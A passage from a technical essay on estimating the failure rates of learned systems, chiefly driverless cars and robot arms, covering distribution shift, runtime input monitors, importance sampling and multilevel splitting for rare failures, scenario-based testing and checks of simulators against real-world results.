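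A profile that was accurate last month can also go out of date as conditions drift. In *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this drift in road tests by the ride-hailing company DiDi. They compressed each recorded scenario into 64 numbers and trained a classifier to tell which of two weeks the scenario came from. The driving software was the same in both weeks. The classifier was right 53.3% of the time, barely better than chance. The differences it found included more U-turns, more large vehicles cutting in, and temporary changes to the road.

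Lu and colleagues then reweighted one week's results to predict how often uncomfortable driving would occur in two later weeks, and came within 1% of the true figure both times. This is encouraging evidence for importance weighting on real roads, but discomfort is much more common than crashes. The method was also sensitive to how they compressed the scenarios, and detected no differences to correct when they used 128 numbers instead of 64.

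Conditions differed more between regions than between weeks. The classifier's accuracy rose to 66.5% when it distinguished two regions instead of two weeks. This implies that some set of situations was at least 33 percentage points more common in one region than in the other, compared with about 7 points between weeks. A new region may also contain situations that the old one lacked, and no weighting can correct for that.

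Deployment can change the operating conditions because other people react to the system. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) cites a field experiment in which drivers accepted smaller gaps and followed more closely around a driverless car, apparently taking advantage of its caution. It also cites a game-theoretic argument that if a car always yields, everyone else does best by taking the gap. Pedestrians may reason similarly. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) describes a controlled experiment with a physical vehicle in which a game-theoretic model explained when pedestrians gave way.

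An automated vehicle's appearance may also affect how other drivers behave around it. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) mentions field experiments in which drivers treated automated vehicles differently only when they could recognise them. A company that tests unmarked cars and then deploys conspicuous ones could therefore measure the wrong operational profile, as could one that relies on recordings of human drivers. More pre-deployment data would not fix this. An update that makes the car more assertive could also change the profile again.

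### How much performance drops

Even with a perfect profile, an assessor needs a failure rate for each condition, and the rate in unfamiliar conditions can be much higher. Researchers first measured this systematically with image classifiers. In 2019, Recht and colleagues published ImageNetV2, a new test set for the ImageNet photo collection, which they built by following the original collection procedure as closely as they could. Classifiers scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it than on the original test set. WILDS, a later benchmark, covers shifts that arise in practice, such as satellite images taken in later years than the training images.

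*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) measures how unfamiliar situations affect learned driving models, using 100 pairs of short routes in the CARLA simulator. Both routes in a pair have the same road and traffic, but one includes something unfamiliar, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian or hay bales across the road. Seven models succeeded on an average of 63% of the familiar routes and 48% of the altered ones. The average drop relative to each model's own success rate on the familiar routes was 22.8%.

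The change looks larger when expressed as failure rates. PlanT 2.0, the learned model that did best on familiar routes, failed on 15% of them and on 42% of the altered routes, nearly three times the rate. In one kind of scenario, a wall blocks the road, usually with a full-size picture of a road printed on it. The scores of the four strongest models fell from near-perfect to zero there. One of these models used lidar, which measures distance and should have detected the wall.

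A rule-based driver that the researchers wrote succeeded on 97.0% of the familiar routes and 95.3% of the altered ones. This suggests that the altered routes are manageable and that a lower score on them doesn't just reflect greater difficulty. Comparing this driver directly with the tested systems would be unfair, though, because it receives perfect information from the simulator and the researchers extended its rules to cover the new scenarios.

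*ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for predicting how other road users will move, is more exposed to this problem. It re-sorts about 45,000 recorded Waymo scenarios so that the test set differs from the training set in a chosen characteristic, and attributes all differences in performance to that shift. But if the test set had denser traffic, for example, its scenarios might be harder for any model, even one trained on dense traffic.

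Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, changed up to three conditions at once in VISTA, a simulator built from recorded drives. Switching from rural to urban roads and switching from day to night each reduced success by about 31%, while moderate rain reduced it by about 7%. Some pairs of changes partly offset each other, but changing the season and the time of day together was especially harmful. An assessor therefore can't work out the failure rate on rainy nights from results on rainy days and dry nights.

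Testing every combination soon requires a large number of tests. The five factors in the study (scene, season, weather, time of day and type of road user) have 96 combinations. By the 3/p rule, showing that a network fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands in each combination would take 288,000 tests in total, all without a failure.

Network design also makes a large difference. Mallak and Maalouf's best small network without pretraining succeeded in 57% of runs under changed conditions. When they gave it image features from large pretrained models, success rose to between 84% and 89%. However, the best version took more than two seconds per decision, which is far too slow for driving.

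Performance can drop without a drop in safety. *Shift & Drift* (2026) tested motion planners on unfamiliar datasets. The rule-based planners made less progress along their routes but had the fewest collisions.

These percentages are not operational failure rates, because the researchers chose the test conditions deliberately and nobody knows how often a car will encounter a wall with a road painted on it.

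### Estimating accuracy without labels

To avoid the cost of labelling images from the new conditions, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed estimating accuracy from the network's own confidence in its answers:

1. Measure the network's error rate on labelled test images, for example 5%.
2. Find the confidence threshold that 5% of those images fall below.
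3. Run the network on unlabelled images from operation and count the share below the same threshold. If it is 12%, the estimated error rate is 12%.

No such method can work for every kind of shift. Suppose a detector reports a pedestrian whenever an image contains an upright shape. In tests, 10% of images contain a pedestrian. The shape appears in 90% of those images and in 10% of the rest, or 18% overall. The detector therefore misses a pedestrian in 1% of all images. In a new city, the shape appears in 26% of images.

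Pedestrians might be twice as common in operation as in testing, in which case the detector misses a pedestrian in 2% of images. Or all upright shapes might be more common, with the same proportion of them being pedestrians as in testing, in which case it misses a pedestrian in only 0.9% of images. The unlabelled images would be the same either way, so no calculation on them can show which explanation is true.

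Garg and colleagues proved the general version of this result. Even an assessor who knows the labelled test distribution and the unlabelled operational distribution completely can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in operation only by making assumptions about the shift that settle how likely each label is for each input. Two common assumptions are that the same image is equally likely to have a given label in testing and in operation, and that each class looks the same in both but its frequency changes. These two assumptions give different answers in the example.

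Their method assumes that the threshold found on test data still separates the right proportion of images in operation. This often held fairly well in experiments on image and text classifiers. The average error of the estimates was about 1 to 7 percentage points for most kinds of shift, usually well below that of earlier methods, but about 7 to 18 points when classes contained new kinds of object. An assessor most needs help with unfamiliar objects, and the network may be confidently wrong about them.

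Errors of this size also make the method unsuitable for estimating small failure probabilities. An error of one percentage point is more than seven times the operational p of 0.00136 in the running example. With about three failures in 10,000 tests, the threshold would depend on the three least confident images. The method is more useful as a warning that accuracy has dropped sharply and that somebody should label new images.

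### Monitors that reject unfamiliar inputs

Developers can add a runtime monitor that rejects unfamiliar inputs and hands control to a person or a simpler system, instead of estimating how the network will perform on those inputs. The assessor then needs to know how often the network fails on the inputs the monitor accepts, how many inputs it rejects, and how safely the fallback handles the rejected ones.

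Suppose the operator adds a monitor to the pedestrian detector that rejects 90% of rainy-night encounters and nothing else. If the monitor's mistakes are independent of the detector's, the failure probability on accepted encounters falls from 0.00136 to about 0.0005. But both may use the same camera, and a water drop on the lens could make the monitor miss the rain and the detector miss the pedestrian. In the worst case, the monitor wrongly accepts every rainy-night encounter in which the detector fails, and the failure probability on accepted encounters is about 0.0015, slightly higher than without the monitor. Testers must therefore count how many of the detector's failures the monitor lets through, because the monitor's miss rate alone doesn't determine the failure probability on accepted encounters.

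Many researchers instead evaluate monitors by how well they detect inputs unlike the training data. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that this is the wrong target, because networks get some unfamiliar inputs right and some familiar ones wrong. It is also unclear when an input counts as unfamiliar. When they brightened test photographs in steps, one classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and 38%. A monitor that rejected everything from the first step onward would discard mostly correct answers, while one that rejected only the last step would let many errors through.

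*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tests three monitors on a network that finds runways in images from a landing aircraft. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the operational design domain. The second checks the image for unusual brightness, colour saturation, randomness or number of edges. The third checks for unusual values inside the network. The table gives the paper's results for 2,212 synthetic images of runways that the network had not seen in training.

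| Monitor | Images rejected | Share of errors caught | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Design domain | 20.5% | 23% | 19.6% |
| Unusual image | 19.1% | 20% | 19.9% |
| Unusual network values | 10.6% | 20% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the three monitors together catch about half of the errors. But the monitors also reject two-fifths of all images, so the error rate on the accepted ones hardly improves. The unusual-image monitor does little better than rejecting 19% of images at random, which would catch about 19% of the errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors still reject too many good images for safety-critical use.

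The unusual-image monitor did better on deliberately degraded images, but its performance varied widely. With the heaviest noise, the network failed on 82% of images and the monitor rejected every one. With the lightest noise, the monitor rejected nearly every image, although the network was right on 68% of them. With a moderate frosted blur, the network failed on 39% of images and the monitor missed about 85% of those failures. This monitor is deliberately simple, and a better one might do well on all three. Even so, a monitor's miss rate applies only to the kinds of shift in its test, so an assessor again faces the problem that operating conditions may differ from those tested.

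Developers can train a monitor to predict the specific failure that matters. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) describes one that predicts when an object detector will miss a person. The monitor combines the detector's internal values with information from a separate, more general model, since the internal values can look normal when the detector is about to fail. This should make the monitor less likely to share the detector's mistakes, but testers still have to measure how often it does.

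Monitors that check one image at a time can overlook gradual drift, in which each image looks ordinary but the mix of images has changed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review, therefore recommends monitoring both single inputs and the overall distribution. It adds that a detected shift may require developers to retrain the network and the monitor and to revise the safety case. *Arguing Reliability of Machine Learning-based Components* (2025) finds that the University of York's guidance does not sufficiently address changes in the operating environment, such as frost or dimmer light. It proposes an extension that requires developers to argue before deployment that such changes will not degrade the component too much.

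## Estimating rare failures in simulation

In a simulator, testers can run thousands of drives at once and decide what happens in each, instead of waiting for dangerous situations to occur on the road. In the simplest method, they draw the traffic, weather and sensor noise for every run at random from the operational profile. The share of runs that end in failure is an estimate of the failure probability p in the simulated world, which may differ from the probability in the real world.

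With n runs, the relative standard error of this estimate (its typical random error as a fraction of p) is

√((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np)

If each run fails with probability p, estimating p with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 failures. If p is 10^−6, that means about 10^8 runs. At ten seconds each, they would occupy one processor for 32 years, or a thousand processors for 12 days, and a software update could require starting again. Bounding p takes fewer runs than estimating it. By the 3/p rule, three million runs without a failure would show with 95% confidence that p is below 10^−6.

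*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) uses direct simulation to estimate the probability of a collision in one kind of encounter at a crossroads. There were 1,028 collisions in 707.2 million runs, which gives a p of about 1.45 × 10^−6 with a relative standard error of 3%. These runs and those for three easier scenarios took three weeks on a computer cluster. This was feasible because the simulator only had to move two vehicles along fixed paths, which is much faster than rendering camera images for a neural network.

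### Importance sampling

Testers can reach the same precision with far fewer runs by making dangerous conditions more common and then correcting for it. They weight each failed run by its probability in operation divided by its probability under the test sampler. Assessors use the same importance weighting when the test mix differs from the operating mix, but here the testers create the difference on purpose.

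Suppose a car crashes whenever the vehicle ahead brakes hard on ice, and never otherwise. Hard braking and ice each occur in one drive in 1,000, independently, so the crash probability p is 10^−6. If testers make each occur independently in half the runs, a quarter of the runs crash, and each crash has a weight of 10^−6/0.25, or 4 × 10^−6. Estimating p with a relative standard error of 10% then takes 300 runs instead of 100 million.

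The saving is so large because the testers already knew what causes the crash. In practice they have to find out, and many use the cross-entropy method to do so:

1. Run a batch of simulations and score each by how close it came to failure, for example by the shortest time to collision.
2. Select the most dangerous runs, such as the worst 1%.
3. Adjust the sampler so that runs like these become more likely.
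4. Repeat until failures are common, then draw a fresh batch from the final sampler and calculate the weighted estimate.

A perfect sampler would generate only failures, in the same proportions as they occur in operation. Every run would then have a weight of exactly p, the probability of failure, so one run would be enough to estimate it. But testers would already need to know p to build this sampler.

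### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting turns one rare event into a chain of common ones. Testers choose a score for closeness to failure, such as the smallest gap between the car and a pedestrian, and a series of ever stricter thresholds. They start with ordinary random runs and keep those that pass the first threshold. They then copy these runs, change the random inputs slightly, and keep the new runs that still pass. From this second batch they measure how many pass the next threshold, and so on until some runs end in failure. The failure probability is the product of the shares:

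p = P(level 1) × P(level 2 | level 1) × … × P(failure | last level before failure)

In the ideal case, a failure with a probability of 10^−6 is split into six levels, each reached from the previous one with probability 0.1. With N runs per level, each level adds (1 − 0.1)/(0.1N), or 9/N, to the squared relative standard error, for a total of about 54/N. A relative standard error of 10% then requires 5,400 runs per level, or about 32,000 altogether, roughly 3,000 times fewer than with ordinary simulation.

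This calculation assumes that the runs at each level are independent and come from exactly the right conditional distribution. In practice, the runs are modified copies of one another, and *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (Helal and Elvira, 2025) lists this dependence among the method's drawbacks. If the dependence tripled the variance, the total would rise to about 97,000 runs, which is still a large saving.

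A more serious assumption is that the score falls steadily as runs get closer to failure, which may not be true for a neural network. Suppose a detector misses people only when they wear dark coats in front of dark walls. In all other runs, the car detects the pedestrian and stops with two metres to spare, so nobody could tell from the size of the gap that coat colour matters.

### Failure modes that the sampler misses

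A sampler can also find one way of failing and miss another. Suppose a car leaves its lane if a gust of wind from the left exceeds 4.75 standard deviations (probability 10^−6) or a gust from the right exceeds 4.42 (probability 5 × 10^−6). The true p is 6 × 10^−6. If the search finds the left-hand failures first and settles on a sampler centred on strong gusts from the left, the testers would typically report a p of 10^−6 after 10,000 runs, with a 95% interval of about 0.95 to 1.05 × 10^−6. The true value is six times as high, but the testers would see no sign of the error in their data.

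Importance sampling is unbiased in theory, but that doesn't help here. The sampler would generate a strong enough gust from the right about once in 4 × 10^19 runs, and that run's weight would be so large that the estimated "probability" would be around 20 billion. Averaged over all possible tests, this overestimate exactly offsets the underestimates, but no tester will ever see it.

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) proved in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that when failures lie on both sides of a bell curve, a sampler that covers only one side underestimates the failure probability even though its reported error is small. They also tested samplers on a problem with two failure regions and a known answer. A cross-entropy sampler restricted to a single bell curve found one region and gave an estimate about 50% too low, with a reported relative error mostly below 5%. Multilevel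 splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. A cross-entropy sampler with two bell curves did well, but testers rarely know in advance how many curves they need.

Helal and Elvira note that methods that repeatedly move one sampler towards the most promising run can miss failure regions. They propose adapting many samplers at once, which makes it more likely that at least one reaches each region but can't rule out that some region was missed.

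A batch of ordinary runs is a useful check on the estimate. If the reported 10^−6 were right, a million runs would produce one failure on average, and four or more only 2% of the time. With the true value of 6 × 10^−6, they would produce four or more about 85% of the time. This check takes a hundredth of the 10^8 runs needed for a full estimate, but it would take about 10^9 runs if p were 10^−9.

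### Conservative bounds

Arief and colleagues propose estimating an upper bound on p instead of p itself. Their method, Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation, depends on an assumption about the shape of the failure region: if some conditions cause a failure, then conditions that are at least as extreme in every respect also cause one. It works as follows:

1. Run simulations with any rare-event sampler and label each run safe or failed.
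2. For every safe run, mark all milder conditions as safe too. If the car stopped in time when the vehicle ahead braked at 6 m/s² on a wet road, it would also have stopped at 5 m/s² on a drier one.
3. Treat everything else as a possible failure. Under the assumption, this region contains every real failure.
4. Train a neural network to draw a simpler boundary around this region, and shift the boundary until it leaves out nothing that step 3 included.
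5. Find the most probable points in the enlarged region, and use importance sampling around all of them to estimate its total probability.

Poor data or a poorly trained network makes the bound too high, though sampling error in the last step can make it too low. Arief and colleagues tried the method on a car following another for 60 seconds while the lead car's acceleration varied randomly. Ordinary simulation found no crash in 10,000 runs. They estimate that checking whether the crash probability is below 10^−8 would take about 400 seconds with their method and 3.7 months with ordinary simulation.

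A simple formula controlled the following car, but a learned system could easily violate the assumption. A car's emergency system might stop it in time when the vehicle ahead brakes very hard, but the car might react too late to moderate braking just below the level that triggers that system. Arief and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not apply in such cases. Their search for the most probable points also assumes that the random inputs follow a bell curve, a requirement they expect to be able to relax.

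Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, avoid assumptions about the shape of the failure region. They draw a fixed share of the runs from the ordinary distribution and the rest from a sampler aimed at suspected failures. If the ordinary share is one half, no run can have a weight above 2, so no single unseen failure can wreck the estimate. They can then prove a bound that holds for any number of runs:

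p ≤ m + √(2V ln(2/β)/n) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(n − 1))

Here m is the weighted estimate, V is the sample variance of the weighted results, W is the largest possible weight, and 1 − β is the confidence level.

In the gust example, 10,000 runs of this mixture would have only about a 2.5% chance of including a strong enough gust from the right. But the last term alone would put the 95% bound at 0.0017 or more, so the testers would not be misled. This safeguard requires many runs when failures are very rare. With half the runs ordinary, the last term is about 17/n, so bringing the bound down to 10^−6 takes at least 17 million runs, compared with three million ordinary runs without a failure under the 3/p rule.

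The method does better when failures are more common, as they were in both of Dietrich and colleagues' tests. In a cruise-control problem with a failure probability of about 0.8%, the bound approached the true value faster than a standard bound from ordinary simulation. For a simulated quadrotor drone, a million runs gave a bound of 1.38% at 99.9999% confidence, compared with 1.43% from ordinary simulation. The true value was about 1.37%.

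### Measured speed-ups for driving systems

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha et al., 2018) was among the first studies to apply importance sampling to a complete learned driving system. They simulated a two-kilometre stretch of Californian highway with five other vehicles, controlled by neural networks trained on recorded traffic. A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a chosen threshold. They tested one driving system based mainly on lidar and another that also used camera images. Importance sampling with the cross-entropy method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as ordinary simulation.

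The gain in precision was smaller. For the rarest event with the lidar system, 100,000 ordinary runs gave an estimate of 20 ± 14 per million, based on two dangerous runs. The same number of cross-entropy runs gave 20 ± 9, about as precise as 250,000 ordinary runs. But O'Kelly and colleagues had used 500,000 runs to train the sampler. At that rate, training would reduce the total number of runs only in an evaluation of more than about 330,000 runs, or if testers could reuse the sampler. They did find that the same settings worked for the camera-based system, with much less training.

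The results also contain a possible sign that cross-entropy sampling missed some failures. For the camera-based system, the cross-entropy estimate was lower than the ordinary one at all four thresholds. At one threshold, the estimates were 190 and 432 per million, about 2.5 standard errors apart. For the lidar system, the cross-entropy estimate was lower than one from a larger ordinary sample at three of the four thresholds. Chance could explain this, since the events at different thresholds overlap, but a sampler that underrepresents some kinds of danger would produce the same pattern.

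In 2023, Feng and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, to train simulated road users to cause collisions. According to Wang and colleagues, methods of this kind often need a lot of data or very many simulations.

Wang and colleagues trained a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators, to produce sequences of sensor errors that make a car collide at their simulated crossroads. Training took 16 to 90 hours on one graphics card. The table compares the model with the cross-entropy method. Each scenario is named after the road the other vehicle arrives from. Coverage measures, from 0 to 1, how much of the variety of real failures the generated ones reproduce.

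| Scenario | Collisions in ordinary runs | Generated runs that collide: diffusion | Generated runs that collide: cross-entropy | Coverage: diffusion | Coverage: cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 1 in 690,000 | 21.3% | 0% | 0.80 | none |
| West | 1 in 46,000 | 0.94% | 0.69% | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| East | 1 in 11,000 | 1.6% | 1.4% | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| North | 1 in 1,300 | 0.48% | 1.3% | 0.90 | 0.48 |

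Collisions were about 147,000 times as common in the generated runs as in ordinary ones in the south scenario, but only six times as common in the north scenario. The cross-entropy method found more collisions in the north scenario, but with much less variety. In the west scenario, even the diffusion model reproduced less than half of the variety. Wang and colleagues could measure this only because they had hundreds of millions of ordinary runs for comparison, which a tester who needs a learned sampler usually won't have.

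### Finding a failure and knowing how often it happens

The 21.3% is the share of the model's own runs that collide, so it does not measure p. To estimate p, a tester would need to weight each run, which requires knowing how likely the diffusion model was to generate it. Wang and colleagues did not calculate this likelihood because they aimed to generate realistic and varied failures.

Other methods stop at the first failure. This is called falsification, because one counterexample disproves the claim that a system always meets a requirement. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)* (Khandait, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) trains a diffusion model on examples of a system's inputs and behaviour, then tilts the model's distribution towards runs that a second network rates as close to failure. The paper proves that tilting makes failures more common if failed runs tend to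 get higher ratings than safe ones.

DiffTilt was compared with FReaK, a leading falsification method, over ten attempts per requirement. On an automatic transmission, FReaK found a violation every time, while DiffTilt never did for three of the ten requirements. Two of these concerned gear changes, where many different inputs get the same score, so the score cannot guide the search. DiffTilt did better on one requirement for a line of five cars, finding a violation after 10 to 18 simulations on average, compared with about 110 for FReaK. On another requirement for the same cars, it succeeded in at most three attempts out of ten. The simulation counts exclude the 4,000 examples used to train the diffusion model, although testers can reuse the model for other requirements on the same system.

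A violation found after 15 simulations might occur once in 1,000 drives or once in a billion. Even developers need to know how often it occurs when they have more faults than they can fix. Testers can still use the failures they find to help estimate this rate by building an importance sampler from them, as Arief and colleagues did.

Rare failures are easier to estimate for language models in one respect, because testers can calculate the exact probability of any output. A model may answer the same request differently each time, so a harmful response could be possible but extremely rare. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a copy of the model until the rare output becomes common, samples from the copy, and weights each output by the ratio of its probabilities under the two models.

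They tested this on more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently, many of which were the appearance of a particular word in a short text. For words with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−7, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including the computation used for training. The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples from the smaller of two models, 95% of estimates for events rarer than 10^−7 were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value, which is accurate enough to tell one in a billion from one in a million. The test models were small, and each estimate applies to one fixed request, so a failure rate in use would also depend on what people ask. Yang and colleagues warn that well-behaved weights in a sample do not prove that the copy covers every way the event can occur.

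### Scenario-based and random testing

Companies that test driverless cars often work from a catalogue of scenarios, such as a vehicle cutting in or a pedestrian crossing at night, and run several tests in each. Random testing instead samples situations as they occur in operation. Zhao and colleagues compared how much each approach improves a car, using a model that Frankl and colleagues developed for ordinary software.

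Suppose the car has a single fault, which causes a failure with probability q in a randomly chosen situation. If a test reveals the fault, developers repair it perfectly. After t random tests, the fault remains with probability (1 − q)^t, so the expected remaining failure probability is

q(1 − q)^t

In scenario-based testing, let dᵢ be the chance that one test in scenario i reveals the fault, and tᵢ the number of tests in that scenario. The expected remaining failure probability is then

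q × (1 − d₁)^t₁ × (1 − d₂)^t₂ × … × (1 − dₙ)^tₙ

Suppose every scenario has the same chance d of revealing the fault. Scenario-based testing then does better than random testing when d is greater than q, which happens when testers are good at choosing difficult situations. If they choose badly, random testing does better.

If the fault lies within one scenario, the result depends on how common that scenario is. The table shows an example with q = 0.0001 and 2,000 tests, which the scenario-based tester divides equally among 20 scenarios. Within the faulty scenario, both testers sample situations as often as they occur in operation.

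| Share of driving in the faulty scenario | Expected remaining p: random testing | Expected remaining p: scenario-based testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.000082 | 0.000037 |
| 5% | 0.000082 | 0.000082 |
| 30% | 0.000082 | 0.000097 |

The two approaches perform equally well at 5%, or one scenario in 20. Scenario-based testing is better for faults in rarer scenarios, provided the catalogue includes them, because it tests those scenarios more often than random sampling would. It is worse for faults in more common scenarios because it uses too many tests elsewhere. The model leaves out severity and imperfect repairs, and real systems have many faults, so a formula this simple cannot settle which approach a company should use.

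### Why coverage does not give the remaining risk

Scenario-based testers often report coverage, the share of the catalogue that they have tested. A car that passes one test in each of 20 scenarios has 100% coverage, and so does a car that passes 100 tests in each. The evidence for the second car is much stronger but still limited. If the most common scenario makes up 30% of driving, Bishop and Povyakalo's bound for mismatched tests gives p ≤ 3 × 0.3/100, or 0.9%, for that car. This assumes that the catalogue is complete and that testers sampled each scenario as it occurs in operation. If the 2,000 tests were instead drawn at random from operation, they would support a bound of 0.15%.

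Coverage also depends on how finely testers divide the catalogue. Tests at 10, 20 and 30 miles an hour cover every speed band if each band is ten miles an hour wide, but only a tenth of the bands if each is one mile an hour wide. Zhao and colleagues cite this arbitrariness as one reason coverage is a poor rule for deciding when to stop testing.

To calculate the remaining risk, an assessor needs to know how often each scenario occurs and how often the car fails in it. Coverage provides neither, and a search for the hardest cases doesn't provide the failure probabilities. Importance sampling within each scenario can estimate those probabilities if testers record the probability of choosing each test, but the scenario frequencies have to come from data on real operation.

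## Checking whether simulated results hold in the real world

A failure probability estimated in simulation describes the simulated world. To find out whether it also describes the real one, an assessor has to compare it with real tests, which have errors of their own. In their paper on scenario-based testing, Zhao and colleagues split the difference between the two estimates into three parts. Let s be the true failure probability in the simulator, r the true one in reality, and ŝ and r̂ the estimates of each. Then

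ŝ − r̂ = (ŝ − s) + (s − r) + (r − r̂)

The first part is sampling error in simulation, which shrinks as testers run more simulations. The middle part is the simulator's bias, which developers can reduce only by changing the simulator, not by running more tests. If simulated rain never leaves drops on the camera lens, even a billion simulated drives will give a very precise but wrong estimate. The last part is sampling error in the real data, which shrinks only with more real tests.

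### Risk estimation fidelity

Zhao and colleagues propose a check they call risk estimation fidelity. A simulator passes if the simulated and real risk estimates differ by less than a chosen tolerance with at least a chosen probability. In their example, the failure is a near-miss, the tolerance is 0.02 and the required probability is 0.95.

1. In 500 road scenarios, the car has 17 near-misses, a rate of 0.034.
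2. In 2,000 comparable simulated scenarios, it has 45, a rate of 0.0225.
3. The difference is −0.0115, with a standard error of √(0.034 × 0.966/500 + 0.0225 × 0.9775/2000), or about 0.0088.
4. If the difference follows a bell curve with that centre and spread, it lies between −0.02 and 0.02 with a probability of about 0.83. The simulator fails the check.

The two estimates differ by less than 0.02. The 0.83 is the probability that estimates from new samples of the same sizes would also differ by less than 0.02, assuming the true difference equals the observed one.

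In the example, doubling the simulated scenarios to 4,000 raises the probability to 0.91, mostly because the simulated rate happens to move closer to the real one, from 0.0225 to 0.0255. If the simulated rate had stayed at 0.0225, the probability would have risen only to 0.84, and unlimited simulation would have raised it only to 0.85, because about 86% of the original variance comes from the 500 road scenarios.

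After developers improve the simulator, the rate rises to 0.029 and the simulator barely passes. If they used the 500 road scenarios to guide their changes, those scenarios are no longer a fair check, as with any reused test set.

Passing is also limited evidence that the simulated failure rate holds on the road. The improved simulator then runs 50,000 scenarios, which give a rate of 0.0283 and a 95% interval of 0.0269 to 0.0298, but that interval is only for the simulated rate. Adding the tolerance of 0.02 on either side widens it to between 0.007 and 0.050, which is wider than the interval of 0.018 to 0.050 from the 500 road scenarios alone. Zhao and colleagues accept that the extra runs count as evidence about the road only if there are other reasons to trust the simulator, such as the quality of its physical models. They also point out that two similar failure rates may come from very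 different failures.

### When the real sample contains no failures

Suppose the car fails in 1 road scenario in 10,000. A sample of 500 road scenarios then has a 95% chance of containing no failures. If it contains none, a simulator in which the car never fails would pass the check at any tolerance, because both estimated failure rates and both estimated standard errors would be zero.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the bell curve is a poor approximation for rare failures, and they leave a Bayesian version of the check to later work. That version would still be limited by the information in the road sample. By the 3/p rule, 500 scenarios without a failure show only that the real failure probability is below about 0.6%, which isn't enough to distinguish a rate of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million. An assessor with enough failure-free road scenarios to confirm a rate below 1 in 10,000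 would not need the simulator for that claim.

Agreement between simulated and real driving on events more frequent than crashes, such as near-misses or hard braking, is some evidence that the simulator reproduces ordinary driving. But a conclusion about crashes depends on the simulator getting the ratio of crashes to near-misses right, just as inferring deaths from injuries depends on the ratio of deaths to injuries.

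### Paired tests with small cars

*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) reports an early measurement of how often simulated driving failures carry over to a physical vehicle. The researchers used a 1:16-scale car on an 11-metre indoor track and a digital twin, a simulated copy of both. Three steering networks drove single laps while software corrupted the camera images with effects such as noise, blur and fog. The researchers ran the resulting 285 set-ups both in simulation and on the physical car.

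The result was equally severe in simulation and on the physical track for 58% of the set-ups, worse on the track for 27% and worse in simulation for 15%. Of the 86 set-ups that passed in simulation, 25 failed on the track. The simulator may not account for all 25 mismatches, because the researchers trained one copy of each network on simulated images and another on real ones, so the simulated and physical cars ran different networks.

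The bias was in the opposite direction for adversarial images. Of the 36 attacks, 16 were less severe on the physical car and none was more severe. Stocco and colleagues suggest that noise in real images disrupts the attack. A single correction factor for the simulator would therefore have been wrong for at least one of the two kinds of test.

They also found that, despite these errors, the simulator could help choose which set-ups to repeat on the physical track. Of the 86 set-ups that passed in simulation, repeating only the 42 where the network was more uncertain about its steering would have caught 21 of the 25 failures.

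*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) examined where such differences arise by comparing four ways of testing a similar small car: pure simulation, ordinary physical driving, physical driving with simulated sensor data, and physical driving with simulated obstacles added to real sensor data. Differences in what the car perceived affected its behaviour more than differences in how it responded to steering and throttle, and the tests with added obstacles came closest to real driving. Testing a physical car with simulated images therefore leaves the larger source of difference in place, at least for this car in two indoor rooms.

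### Right order, wrong failure rate

Running the same test in simulation and in the real world is easier with robot arms than with cars, and researchers have recently done this using identical software in both settings. The software is usually a learned policy, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) tested four policies and one language-model agent on a low-cost arm, with tasks such as placing a spool between a whistle and a roll of tape. Each system attempted each of 45 object layouts once in a digital twin and once on the physical arm.

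| System | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol agent, with Galaxea 0.5 for grasping | 84% | 64% |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% |
| MolmoAct2 | 24% | 16% |

The systems rank in the same order in both columns, which would happen by chance only once in 120 times. But the best system failed in 36% of attempts on the real arm, more than twice the 16% in simulation. Across all systems, 57 attempts succeeded in simulation and failed in reality, while 10 did the opposite. Some of the causes were mundane. For example, the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm knocked it out of place more easily.

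Policies can succeed more often in reality than in simulation, so Hickok's advice to treat simulated success as an upper bound on real success isn't safe as a general rule. In *GSWorld* (2025), two policies did worse in simulation than in reality on all four tasks. *SimFoundry* (2026) reports a dish-stacking task in which one policy succeeded in 100% of real trials and 34% of simulated ones.

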